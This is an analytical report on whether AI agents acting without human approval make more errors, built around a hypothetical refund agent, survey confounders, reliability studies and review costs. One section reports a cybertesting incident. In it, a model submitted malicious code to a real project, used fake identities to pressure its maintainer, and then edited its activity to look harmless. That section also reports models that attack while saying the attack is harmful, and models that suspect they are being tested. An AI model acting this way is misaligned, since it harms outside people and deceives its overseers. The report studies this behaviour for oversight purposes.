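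Firms with different controls also tend to differ in other ways. Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring for data and AI systems, surveyed 260 builders (engineers and architects) and leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Sekuj (2026), in *New Monte Carlo Research*, reports that where the engineering team alone was accountable for agent failures, 63% of builders had discovered an agent using data or systems they did not know it could reach. Where engineering and leadership shared accountability, 39% had. But organisations with shared accountability also deployed their agents more slowly and deliberately, so the 24-point difference could come from the shared accountability, the slower pace or the extra preparation it allows.

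It is also unclear whether autonomous firms have weaker controls. EY's survey suggested the opposite, because firms with full controls were more willing to let agents act without approval. If we reverse the example, so that 80 of the high-autonomy firms have strong controls and only 20 of the low-autonomy firms do, the rates become 30% for high-autonomy firms and 60% for low-autonomy firms. Autonomy would then look protective even though it still made no difference. If autonomy did cause harm, the strong controls at the same firms could offset that harm and hide it.

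When a clerk approves each refund, that approval is a control, and giving the agent autonomy means removing it. A comparison that holds human approval equal along with the other controls will therefore miss part of the effect of autonomy. Researchers should instead match firms on their other controls, such as payment caps, alerts and access limits, and let human approval vary.

### Harder tasks

Suppose an agent gets 1% of routine refunds wrong and 10% of disputed ones, where the customer and the records disagree. A retailer that gives it equal numbers of each will see an error rate of 5.5%. A retailer that gives it nine routine refunds for every disputed one will see 1.9%. If only the first retailer lets the agent pay without approval, autonomy will appear to almost triple the error rate, even though both retailers use the same agent.

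Some evidence suggests that cautious firms give their agents easier or less important work. Fortune (2025) reported that executives worried about governance and regulation tended to keep agents away from customer-facing and mission-critical work. In G2's *Bounded Autonomy*, 42% of respondents said that AI automation failed when it met exceptions and judgment calls, compared with 28% who mentioned inconsistent or incorrect outputs. Firms that automate only the predictable part of a process would avoid many of those failures. Sukharevsky, a senior partner at McKinsey, suggested that high performers had extra trouble because they probably use AI in mission-critical settings, where firms also monitor it closely. If so, harder tasks and better detection contributed to the result, along with the larger number of uses.

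The opposite can also happen within a single firm. The retailer might let its agent pay routine refunds without approval and send every disputed one to a clerk. The unsupervised refunds would then have fewer errors than the supervised ones, even if removing approval had slightly increased errors in the routine refunds.

Comparing agents only on the same kind of task, such as routine refunds under $50, removes this problem. Where firms do different kinds of work, researchers could give each firm's agent the same test cases. Edmondson used a related method in her hospital study. She wondered whether the better-led units treated sicker patients, so she adjusted for severity of illness, and the link between leadership and errors became slightly stronger.

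### Errors that change autonomy

Errors can also affect how much autonomy a firm allows. If the small-refund version overpays forty customers in March, the retailer may go back to the drafting version in April. A June survey that asked about current autonomy and the past year's incidents would record a closely supervised agent with an incident. Firms whose agents make few errors, by contrast, may give them more autonomy. HFS Research found that nearly 80% of executives still ran agentic systems with people approving key decisions, and that trust and accountability determined whether agents were allowed to act. If trust comes from good results, firms will give more autonomy to agents with low error rates, and autonomy will look safer in surveys than it is.

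Reverse causation could explain *more* errors at autonomous firms only if errors pushed firms towards autonomy. That seems less likely, but among respondents to VentureBeat's July survey, those whose agents had failed in front of customers were the keenest to drop human review. Some may have concluded that their reviewers were slow and had not prevented the failure.

The same problem affects results about controls. A firm that withdrew an agent in 2024 and then spent a year building guardrails would appear in Sinch's survey as a mature firm with a withdrawal, even though it built the guardrails because of the failure. Sinch's *Investing in trust isn't enough* (2026) reports that 38% of organisations that had already deployed agents had engineering teams that spent most of their time on guardrails, compared with 29% of those that had not. The difference may reflect responses to failures, although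 running more agents would also create more of this work.

Researchers can test the order of events by recording each firm's controls and its agents' autonomy first, then counting errors later. This requires going back to the same firms, which is practical, since 552 people answered both the 2025 and 2026 McKinsey surveys. If each had reported their agents' autonomy in the first year and their errors per task in the second, researchers could tell whether autonomy came before a rise in errors.

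### Who answers

In the Monte Carlo survey, 58% of leaders said their organisation had documented and agreed criteria for when an agent is ready for real use, compared with 46% of builders. Leaders were also more likely to report reviews after incidents and automatic rollback. Among the most senior technical leaders, 82% said they had clear authority to intervene, but half had already discovered an agent using data or systems they did not know about.

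Who answers a survey can affect the results more than the difference being measured. Sinch's *The visibility gap that’s dividing leaders* (2026) reports that 78% of technical leaders said their organisation had withdrawn an agent, compared with 69% of business leaders. That 9-point gap is larger than the 7-point gap between firms with fully mature guardrails and the average. Job titles may also affect which firms count as mature. In healthcare, 36% of top executives called their guardrails fully mature, compared with 18% of directors and managers. The "mature" group could therefore contain a higher share of top executives than the rest of the sample, so Sinch may partly have been comparing people in different jobs.

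A survey about autonomy could have the same problem. An engineer may know that an agent runs without approval and that it failed last month, while a finance director at the same firm knows neither. If the survey reaches both kinds of employee, those who report more autonomy will also report more errors, even if every firm in the sample is identical.

Two McKinsey surveys with different respondents and different wording produced very different figures. *The state of AI in 2025* found that 51% of respondents at organisations using AI had seen a negative consequence. *State of AI trust in 2026* surveyed people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations, and only about 8% reported an AI-related incident. "Incident" is a narrower term than "negative consequence", which included inaccurate answers. The specialists may also have known more, or have been reluctant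 to report failures in their own area, but the two percentages don't show how much each of these factors mattered.

Researchers could measure the effect of who answers by asking an engineer and an executive at each firm the same questions, then checking both sets of answers against the firm's records. If the link between autonomy and errors appears in the answers but not in the records, it comes from the respondents.

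### Errors that surveys miss

These explanations do not show that autonomy is harmless. Without the clerk's approval, some wrong refunds will go out that the clerk would have stopped. Autonomy can also do harm by increasing exposure. If an agent that makes one error per 1,000 refunds goes from 100 refunds a year to 2,000 after the retailer drops approval, the retailer should expect two wrong payments a year instead of one every ten years. The agent is no less reliable, but the retailer loses more money. The retailer needs the error rate to judge the agent and the total number of errors to judge the likely damage.

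The true effect of autonomy could also be larger than surveys suggest, because errors are easier to miss when nobody watches the agent work. Suppose the drafting version makes 10 errors per 1,000 refunds and the clerk notices 90% of them, while the small-refund version makes 20 and the retailer's alerts catch 30%. The retailer would record 9 errors per 1,000 from the supervised agent and 6 from the autonomous one, so autonomy would appear to have cut the error rate by a third when it had actually doubled it.

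Poor detection of this kind seems common. Builders in the Monte Carlo survey were more likely to learn of a failure from a customer complaint (52%) or from engineers' manual work (42%) than from automated detection. Complaints are a bad way to find overpayments, because a customer who receives $45 for a $25 order has little reason to report it. Reports from hospital staff can also miss most errors. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in which independent reviewers found about 1,000 medication errors for every one that staff had reported.

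Firms can also drop out of the comparison. If the retailer's agent fails so badly that the retailer stops using agents, a later survey of firms that use agents will not include that retailer. If the most autonomous agents are the most likely to fail this way, those that remain in the survey will look safer than the whole group was.

### Questions to ask and data to collect

A reader who meets a new survey on this subject can learn a lot from its questionnaire and its description of the sample:

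- What counted as an error or incident, and did near misses and withdrawn agents count too?
- How many tasks did the agents do, or did the survey only ask whether anything had gone wrong?
- How would a respondent's firm have found out about an error that no customer complained about?
- Did "autonomy" mean that agents were acting without approval, or that the firm had given them wide access or planned to drop approval later?
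- Were the more autonomous agents doing the same kind of work as the others?
- Did anyone check the controls that firms said they had?
- Did the survey establish whether the autonomy came before the errors?
- Who answered, and would a colleague in another job have given the same answer?
- Does the sponsor sell a remedy for the problem the survey found?

No survey is likely to do well on all of these, and some weaknesses matter more than others. For example, a larger sample would not help with Teleport's comparison, which was about access.

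To settle whether autonomy causes the errors, we would need the number of errors per task for agents that work with and without human approval, broken down by task type, severity and level of control. The retailer could record for every refund whether it was routine or disputed, whether a person approved it, and which caps and alerts were active. Someone outside the team would then work out the correct amount for a random sample of refunds, including ones that had triggered no alerts. If unapproved refunds had a higher error rate than approved ones of the same type under the same caps and alerts, autonomy would be a much more likely cause.

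The measure of severity should not depend on the firm's controls. In IBM's survey, 17% of incidents were high severity, meaning they took more than four hours to contain. By that definition, a retailer that can switch its agent off quickly has fewer severe incidents, even if its incidents cost just as much. Money lost and the number of customers affected would be better measures.

The comparison would also need many tasks because errors are rare. Researchers would have to check about 23,500 refunds with approval and 23,500 without to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one error per 1,000 refunds from two at the usual 5% significance level. They would need as many again for each additional task type or level of control they wanted to examine separately. Judging by the Cequence survey, many firms would struggle to supply the records.

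Even if the records were complete, the retailer would have chosen which refunds the agent could issue without approval, perhaps for reasons nobody wrote down. Researchers can remove that choice by randomly assigning refunds to an agent that needs approval or one that doesn't.

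## What experiments show about autonomy and error

An experiment can give an agent the same tasks with and without a person involved, so neither heavier use nor harder work can explain a difference in errors. Few published experiments do this. More measure how often agents fail without help, which is the error rate a firm accepts when it stops requiring approval. These results suggest that autonomy lets errors build up for longer before anyone can catch them, rather than making a model worse at any single step. How much this buildup matters depends on the length of the task, the agent, and how well the person would have checked its work.

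### How errors accumulate

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. It completes a task of n steps with probability 0.99^n, which is about 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100. The refund agent might need 10 steps to go from reading a complaint to confirming the payment. Matching a month of refunds to the retailer's bank statements could take hundreds of steps.

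If a check after every 10 steps finds and repairs 90% of failures, the failure rate of the whole task falls from 63% to 9%, even though the agent itself is no more reliable. A block of 10 steps succeeds if the agent makes no error (90.4%) or if the check repairs the failure (90% of the other 9.6%, which is 8.6%). Each block then succeeds 99.0% of the time, and all ten blocks succeed about 91% of the time.

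| Checks on a 100-step task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Every 10 steps, repairing 50% of failures | 61% |
| Every 10 steps, repairing 90% of failures | 91% |
| Once at the end, repairing 90% of failures | 94% |

One check at the end does slightly better than ten along the way because the last row assumes a reviewer can look at 100 finished steps and fix every error nine times out of ten, however many steps went wrong. Doing so is much harder than reviewing 10 steps. The repair may also mean redoing most of the work, and it comes too late if the agent has already paid the wrong customer. Frequent checks are useful because errors are easier to find in a short stretch of work and have had less time to do damage.

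The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally hard and that the agent never corrects itself. Real agents do correct themselves. If the refund agent finds no order under a customer's name, for example, it can search by email address instead. An agent that repaired half of its errors would complete the 100-step task 61% of the time without outside checks.

Errors also cluster. An agent that opens the wrong customer's order at step two may do the next eight steps perfectly and still pay the wrong amount. Its own checks may not help, because the payment will match the order it opened. In the extreme case, if an agent gets either every step of a task right or every step wrong, 99% success per step means 99% success on the whole task, whatever its length. The 37% is therefore a prediction for one kind of agent, and measurements are needed to show how close real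 agents come to it.

### Success on longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this figure describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent can run by itself. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people.

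Time horizons have grown quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives early 2026 figures of about 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, reportedly reached at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When it introduced those tasks in January, METR (2026) noted that few of them were beyond the latest models. Newer models may therefore have horizons too long for this test to measure.

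Even a 16-hour horizon is little help in deciding whether an agent should pay refunds by itself, because it is measured at a 50% success rate, which no retailer would accept. Horizons are much shorter at higher reliability. GPT-5's was only 25 minutes at 80% success, according to METR figures that the forum user tdko posted. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, so the best-known measure of agents' abilities stops well short of the reliability that many businesses need. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

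Researchers have tried to fill the gap with a formula. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. The model resembles radioactive decay. Ord suggests that it would arise if a task were a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, much like the 99% example. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is:

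0.5^(t/h)

The constant-rate formula predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, well above the 25 minutes METR reported. Ord has since changed his mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he accepts that the chance of failing per minute probably falls as a task continues. If so, agents do better than the formula predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

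A more flexible formula, 0.5^((t/h)^κ), allows for this. A κ of 1 gives the constant rate, and a smaller κ means that failures come disproportionately early. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of the cost of agents, cites a reanalysis of METR's data by Hamilton that put κ at about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the two formulas give these predictions:

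| Time the task would take a person | Success at a constant failure rate (κ = 1) | Success at a falling failure rate (κ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99.5% | 97.9% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 89% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 32% |

Firms are most likely to hand over short tasks, where the difference looks small. Over 2,000 five-minute tasks, though, a constant rate predicts about 10 failures and the falling rate about 42. Both curves come from technical tasks that are clearer and more self-contained than most office work, so neither number is a forecast for refunds. Still, the numbers show that a long time horizon does not guarantee near-perfect work on short tasks.

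The failure rate may fall because agents correct their own mistakes, or because they fail early on tasks they cannot do, so the attempts still running are mostly ones they can finish. METR's results give some support to the second explanation. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If every attempt had been a coin toss, all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

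Whether an agent's errors follow a pattern affects where human reviewers are useful. If a retailer's agent always fails on refunds that involve two discount codes, the retailer can learn this and send those cases to a clerk, since running the agent again will not fix them. If the same agent fails on a random 5% of ordinary refunds, no rule about which cases to review will separate the failures from the refunds it handled correctly.

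### Consistency over repeated runs

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University tested this directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They gave 15 models the same tasks five times each and measured how often the outcome changed. The models ranged from early 2024 releases to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all released in 2026. The tasks came from two sets. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web research and work with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds, and most closely resembles the retailer's agent of anything in these studies.

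Their measure separates consistency from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes or five failures out of five both score 1, four out of five scores 0.36, and three out of five scores 0.04. The researchers then average the scores over all tasks. Two agents can both be right 80% of the time and have very different scores:

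- An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the other 20% scores 1.
- An agent that succeeds four times out of five on every task scores 0.36.

A customer who complains twice about the same order would get the same answer from the first agent but might get different answers from the second.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the latest ones had not reliably improved on both sets of tasks. Where possible, the researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice, so the variation came from other sources. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. *New Paper*, which announced an earlier version of the research, gave consistency scores of 30% to 75%, but the team later corrected its calculation, so that range is out of date.

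Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. This measure also covers how well agents handle faults and rewording, and how accurately they judge their own chances of success. Princeton's *Key Findings* reports moderate gains in structured settings and barely any on open-ended tasks. Many models remained sensitive to wording, so a request to "end my plan" could produce a different result from a request to cancel a subscription. They handled technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding, much better.

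The most recent models violated the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common type of violation for every model. A cap on payments would limit the cost of these errors but would not prevent them.

These results have limits. The airline test used only 26 tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24, and it relied on another AI model to judge violations. The researchers tried only one way of connecting the models to their tools on each set of tasks. A retailer could get better results with an agent built for its own refund policy, or worse results if its customers write less clearly than the simulated ones.

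Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents should be more reliable the more autonomy they have. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but they consider it unacceptable as an autonomous system. That argument depends on the person catching most of the failures and doing little harm to the successful work.

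### Adding a person to the same task

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a web-browsing agent working alone with the same agent assisted by a person, who could pause it, take over and hand control back. In case studies on five common websites, the shared arrangement had the highest success rate, 95%, and people performed only 15.2% of the steps. The study was small and its users were paying attention, so it is better evidence of what human involvement can achieve than of what a clerk on a long shift would achieve.

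*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on GAIA, with a simulated user in place of real people. The agent completed 30.3% of tasks alone and 51.9% when it could consult the simulated user, who had extra information about the task. It asked for help in only about one task in ten. Much of the benefit presumably came from the extra information. In the same way, a clerk who knows that a warehouse shipped the wrong shoes last week can help the refund agent more than a clerk who sees only what the agent sees.

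The stage at which people take part also matters. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. It varied whether users took part in planning the steps, carrying them out, or both. The agents worked well when the plan was good and users took part in carrying it out where necessary. But plans that only looked plausible easily led users to misjudge the agent, so involving a person in planning does not guarantee that a bad plan will be stopped.

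In other experiments, involving people made the results much worse. For *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three AI models or any other source they liked. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the people who used other sources.

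The models were chatbots, not agents, and the participants were not reviewers. A model working alone received the full written scenario, while participants using a model had to decide which details to give it and which of its suggestions to believe. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about how information gets lost between a person and an AI system than about how people approve finished work. A retailer could have the same problem if a clerk summarised each complaint for the agent instead of letting it read the original.

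Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed more gain. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but it tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of these experiments predate current agents, but approving or refusing a refund is the kind of decision task in which combining people and AI lowered performance.

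A competent reviewer can add more errors than they remove. Suppose the refund agent gets 100 of 10,000 refunds wrong. A clerk fixes 90 of those but also wrongly "corrects" 1% of the 9,900 that were right, which adds 99 new errors and raises the total from 100 to 109. With a weaker agent that gets 1,000 refunds wrong, the same clerk fixes 900 and spoils 90, which lowers the total from 1,000 to 190. The clerk is equally accurate in both cases, but the better agent leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct refunds to spoil.

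So to judge the value of human involvement, a firm needs to know the agent's error rate, how many errors its reviewers catch, and how many they introduce. The last two depend partly on how the firm organises approval. None of these experiments randomly assigned a company's live transactions to an agent with or without human approval.

### What happens when automation fails

Research on older automation suggests that average results can obscure an important drawback. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that varied how much of a task a machine did. It ranked the arrangements by "degree of automation", which rises when the machine does more at a given stage of the work or takes on later stages. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

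Performance was better with more automation while the machine worked properly, and people's workload tended to fall, though less clearly. When the automation failed, performance was worse with more automation, and people understood less of what was happening. These problems were most likely when the machine selected actions rather than only analysing information.

The refund agent crosses that line when it starts drafting refunds for a clerk to approve, because proposing a specific refund means selecting an action. A tool that shows the clerk the order and the relevant policy only analyses information. The clerk has the final say on each draft but may gradually stop working out the right amount before looking at the agent's answer. If the findings carry over, some of the harm from automation would appear before the retailer gave its agent any authority to pay.

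The likely mechanism does carry over from autopilots to language models. People who no longer do a task lose track of its details and get less practice. This would also explain how a retailer could see fewer errors every month after giving an AI agent more autonomy, and then handle a major failure badly. If the order system began returning prices in the wrong currency, staff who had processed refunds all morning would probably notice before staff who had only watched a dashboard.

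Other parts of this evidence apply less well to AI agents. The experiments mostly put an operator in charge of a simulated system, such as an aircraft or an industrial process, where a failure called for a prompt response. An AI agent may write a convincing explanation for a wrong refund, and nobody may notice the error. Agents also fail more often and less predictably than much of the older automation, and these failures might keep reviewers alert or wear them out. The meta-analysis summarised its results by statistical significance, so it gives the direction of the effect but not the size a firm should expect.

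### Actions outside the agent's remit

An agent that makes fewer mistakes will not necessarily take fewer actions beyond its authority, because some of those actions require skill. The clearest example comes from a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models.

UK AISI tested whether seven models could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network, and ran the exercise 122 times. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also records. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

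In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI discovered the activity when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

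The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had not specifically told them not to use the internet in this way or deceive people. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task appear to have no solution within its intended limits. But Mythos 5 also went beyond those limits in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

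Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", so it might have believed they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the incident, as reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They stopped the record just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They then edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on in long tasks, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model continued from there in a simulation without internet access.

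After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. However, when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. An agent's answers about its limits are therefore weak evidence that it will respect them.

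The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside its task.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
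| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

No person approved the models' steps in any of these runs, so differences in autonomy cannot explain why attack rates ranged from 0% to 60%. Autonomy gave every model the opportunity to attack, but the rate depended on the model. Two firms that give different agents the same autonomy could therefore face very different risks, and a survey that recorded only the degree of autonomy would not show why.

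The low rates warrant some caution. Anthropic's newer models suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested, which may be why they held back. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. All the scenarios were cybersecurity challenges, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim that the rates apply to other work, such as customer service.

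The models also gave different reasons for stopping. Opus 5, the newer Anthropic models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. GPT-5.5's 0% might therefore rise if an attack were easier.

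## Deciding whether more autonomy is worth its errors

An error count measures how often an agent goes wrong, but not what its errors cost or what preventing them would cost. If errors are cheap and checks are expensive, a retailer may be better off letting more errors through.

Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 refunds a month and gets 1% of them wrong. Of the 500 large refunds, 5 are wrong and lose the retailer $500 each. Of the 9,500 small ones, 95 are wrong and lose $40 each. A clerk's review costs $2 per refund and catches 80% of errors.

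| Refunds that clerks review | Cost of review | Errors that get through | Cost of those errors | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $20,000 | 20 | $1,260 | $21,260 |
| None | $0 | 100 | $6,300 | $6,300 |
| Large ones only | $1,000 | 96 | $4,300 | $5,300 |

Reviewing only the large refunds is cheapest, although it lets through almost five times as many errors as reviewing everything. Reviewing the small refunds too would stop another 76 errors and save $3,040, but the clerks' time would cost $19,000.

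Whether a review pays for itself depends on the chance p that the refund is wrong, the loss L if it is, the share r of errors that reviewers catch and the cost c of the review. It is worthwhile when:

r × p × L > c

For a large refund, the left side is 0.8 × 0.01 × $500, or $4, which is twice the cost of review. For a small one, it is 32 cents. Reviewing small refunds would make sense only if the agent got more than 6.25% of them wrong.

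*Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulated refund task, where reversing a wrong refund cost twice as much as manually retrying one that the agent had held back. A policy that knew these costs in advance had a lower total cost than policies that learned from feedback, but it made more wrong refunds.

The rule above treats every error as separate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a model in which unreviewed errors lead to further errors. If a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action and β the strength of the knock-on effect, the average cost per action is:

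c(1 − a) + ah(1 + βa)

With no knock-on effect, the cheapest choice is to review everything if the expected harm, h, is greater than the review cost, c, and nothing otherwise. With β at 1.5, an agent should take 78% of its actions without review if the expected harm is about a third of the review cost, 8% if it is 80% of the review cost, and none if it is more than the review cost. For the retailer's small refunds, the expected harm is only a fifth of the review cost, so under the model the cheapest choice is to review none of them, even with β at 1.5. The model is conceptual, and its β is an assumption.

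### The cost of checking

The retailer's choice also depends on how carefully the clerks check. If they caught fewer than 40% of the wrong large refunds, reviewing those refunds would cost more than it saved. If they approved everything without looking, the retailer would lose $7,300 a month, which is $1,000 more than with no review.

A clerk may have good reason not to check the AI's work. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how much effort to spend checking the result. The worker considers only their own effort and reward, so even a perfectly rational worker can benefit from delegating in a way that harms the institution. For instance, a clerk who earns a fixed amount per approved refund gains nothing by spending two minutes on a check that saves the retailer an expected $4. In the model,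 a tiny difference in the ability to spot errors can determine whether a worker checks at all. Review may therefore collapse without warning the retailer through a gradual decline.

Checking an agent's work can also take more time than the agent saves. For *The State of the Agent* (2026), Rubrik Zero Labs surveyed 1,625 IT and security leaders through Wakefield Research, and 81% agreed, strongly or somewhat, that agents currently take more time to audit and monitor manually than they were supposed to save. Rubrik sells software that monitors agents, audits their actions and undoes their mistakes (Rubrik, 2026), so it benefits if firms conclude that manual checking takes too long.

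The survey recorded whether people agreed with a statement, not how many hours they spent or saved. IT and security leaders see the work of monitoring agents directly, while much of the time saved may be in other departments. Rubrik Zero Labs suspects that business leaders and IT staff view the benefits differently. The result is better evidence that frustration with checking is widespread than that four in five firms lose time overall.

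Even a firm that loses time reviewing an agent's proposals has several options. If a clerk needs five minutes to process a refund by hand and two to review the agent's proposal, having the agent draft the refund saves three minutes. But if the clerk has to spend six minutes reading a long log to understand each proposal, the agent adds a minute per refund. The retailer could then make the proposals easier to check, stop checking those for small refunds, or stop using the agent.

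### What the agent replaces

The three totals in the table all assume that the retailer uses the agent. To decide whether to use it, the retailer has to compare it with whatever would otherwise do the work. If clerks working by hand would make 150 errors a month, the agent reduces errors even without review. If they would make 30, the unreviewed agent adds 70, which would cost about $4,400 if large and small errors kept the same proportions. The agent could still be worth using, because clerks would need more than 800 hours to process 10,000 refunds at five minutes each. The retailer would also have to include the agent's running costs, which the table omits because they are the same in every row.

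Human customer-service workers often fail to resolve a problem the first time. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 680,676 customer-service chats on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, the great majority of them handled by people. After 43% of the chats, the customer contacted the platform again about the same issue within a week. A manager who didn't know the human rate might consider a 40% repeat rate unacceptable for an AI agent.

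The study was a randomised experiment with 647 workers in August 2024. Some workers supervised an AI agent on routine chats, while the others handled every chat themselves. With the agent, routine chats took 16.8% less time, and customers were about as likely to come back with the same issue. But customers rated the service 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Workers who had the agent received slightly higher ratings on the chats they still handled themselves, apparently because they could give those chats more attention. Comparing only the agent's chats would miss that benefit.

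Wang and colleagues matched the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start, and found that ratings were lower when a worker had to take over from the agent. When monitoring software called in a worker because the customer was already frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower and repeat contacts were 6 percentage points higher. When workers stepped in earlier on their own initiative, ratings were 0.52 points lower, and there was weak evidence of fewer repeat contacts. A retailer that relies on staff to take over difficult cases should therefore account for the worse results of late takeovers.

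The Taobao agent is more than two years old, and current models vary widely in performance. *Argo-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which agents search a delivery platform's records for couriers and customers who abuse refunds. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99, one point more than the benchmark's reference solution, while GPT-6 Astra scored 49 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4. The retailer needs the error rate for its chosen agent on its own refunds, because a rate for AI agents in general would be of little use.

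Agents and people may also make different kinds of mistakes. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that the agents it tested, which are now outdated, sometimes invented data when they struggled to read bills stored as images, a trivial task for people. A clerk who cannot read a receipt will probably ask for another copy. If an agent makes up a plausible amount instead, its error is harder to find, even if the agent and the clerk have the same error rate.

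Sometimes the alternative to an agent is ordinary software, such as a rule that refunds every order as soon as the warehouse scans the returned item. The agent would have to do better than the rule on those orders and better than clerks on the rest.

Delay also costs money. Suppose that reviewing a refund makes the customer wait an extra day, that one waiting customer in 20 contacts the retailer, and that answering costs $5. Reviewing everything would then cost another $2,500 a month, while reviewing only the large refunds would cost another $125. In other work, waiting can do far more harm than an occasional mistake. A bank that waits for a clerk before blocking a stolen card may lose more money than it would by sometimes blocking the wrong card.

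### Failures that averages hide

So far, the agent has made a steady 100 errors a month. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each month of a much larger failure, such as a faulty policy update that makes the agent pay 3,000 wrong refunds of $40 each, for a loss of $120,000. This adds an expected $2,400 a month to any option that leaves small refunds unreviewed, so the total for reviewing only large refunds rises from $5,300 to $7,700. A spending cap that stopped the agent after 100 of these wrong refunds would limit the loss to $4,000 and the expected cost to $80 a month.

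Even without the cap, reviewing only the large refunds is still cheaper on average than reviewing everything. But the average monthly loss of $7,700 combines losses of about $5,300 in 49 months out of 50 with a loss of about $125,300 in the other. A six-month trial would have an 89% chance of missing the large failure, in which case the uncapped agent would look as safe as the capped one. A large chain could absorb the large loss, but a shop with $50,000 in the bank might close before savings in other months could offset it.

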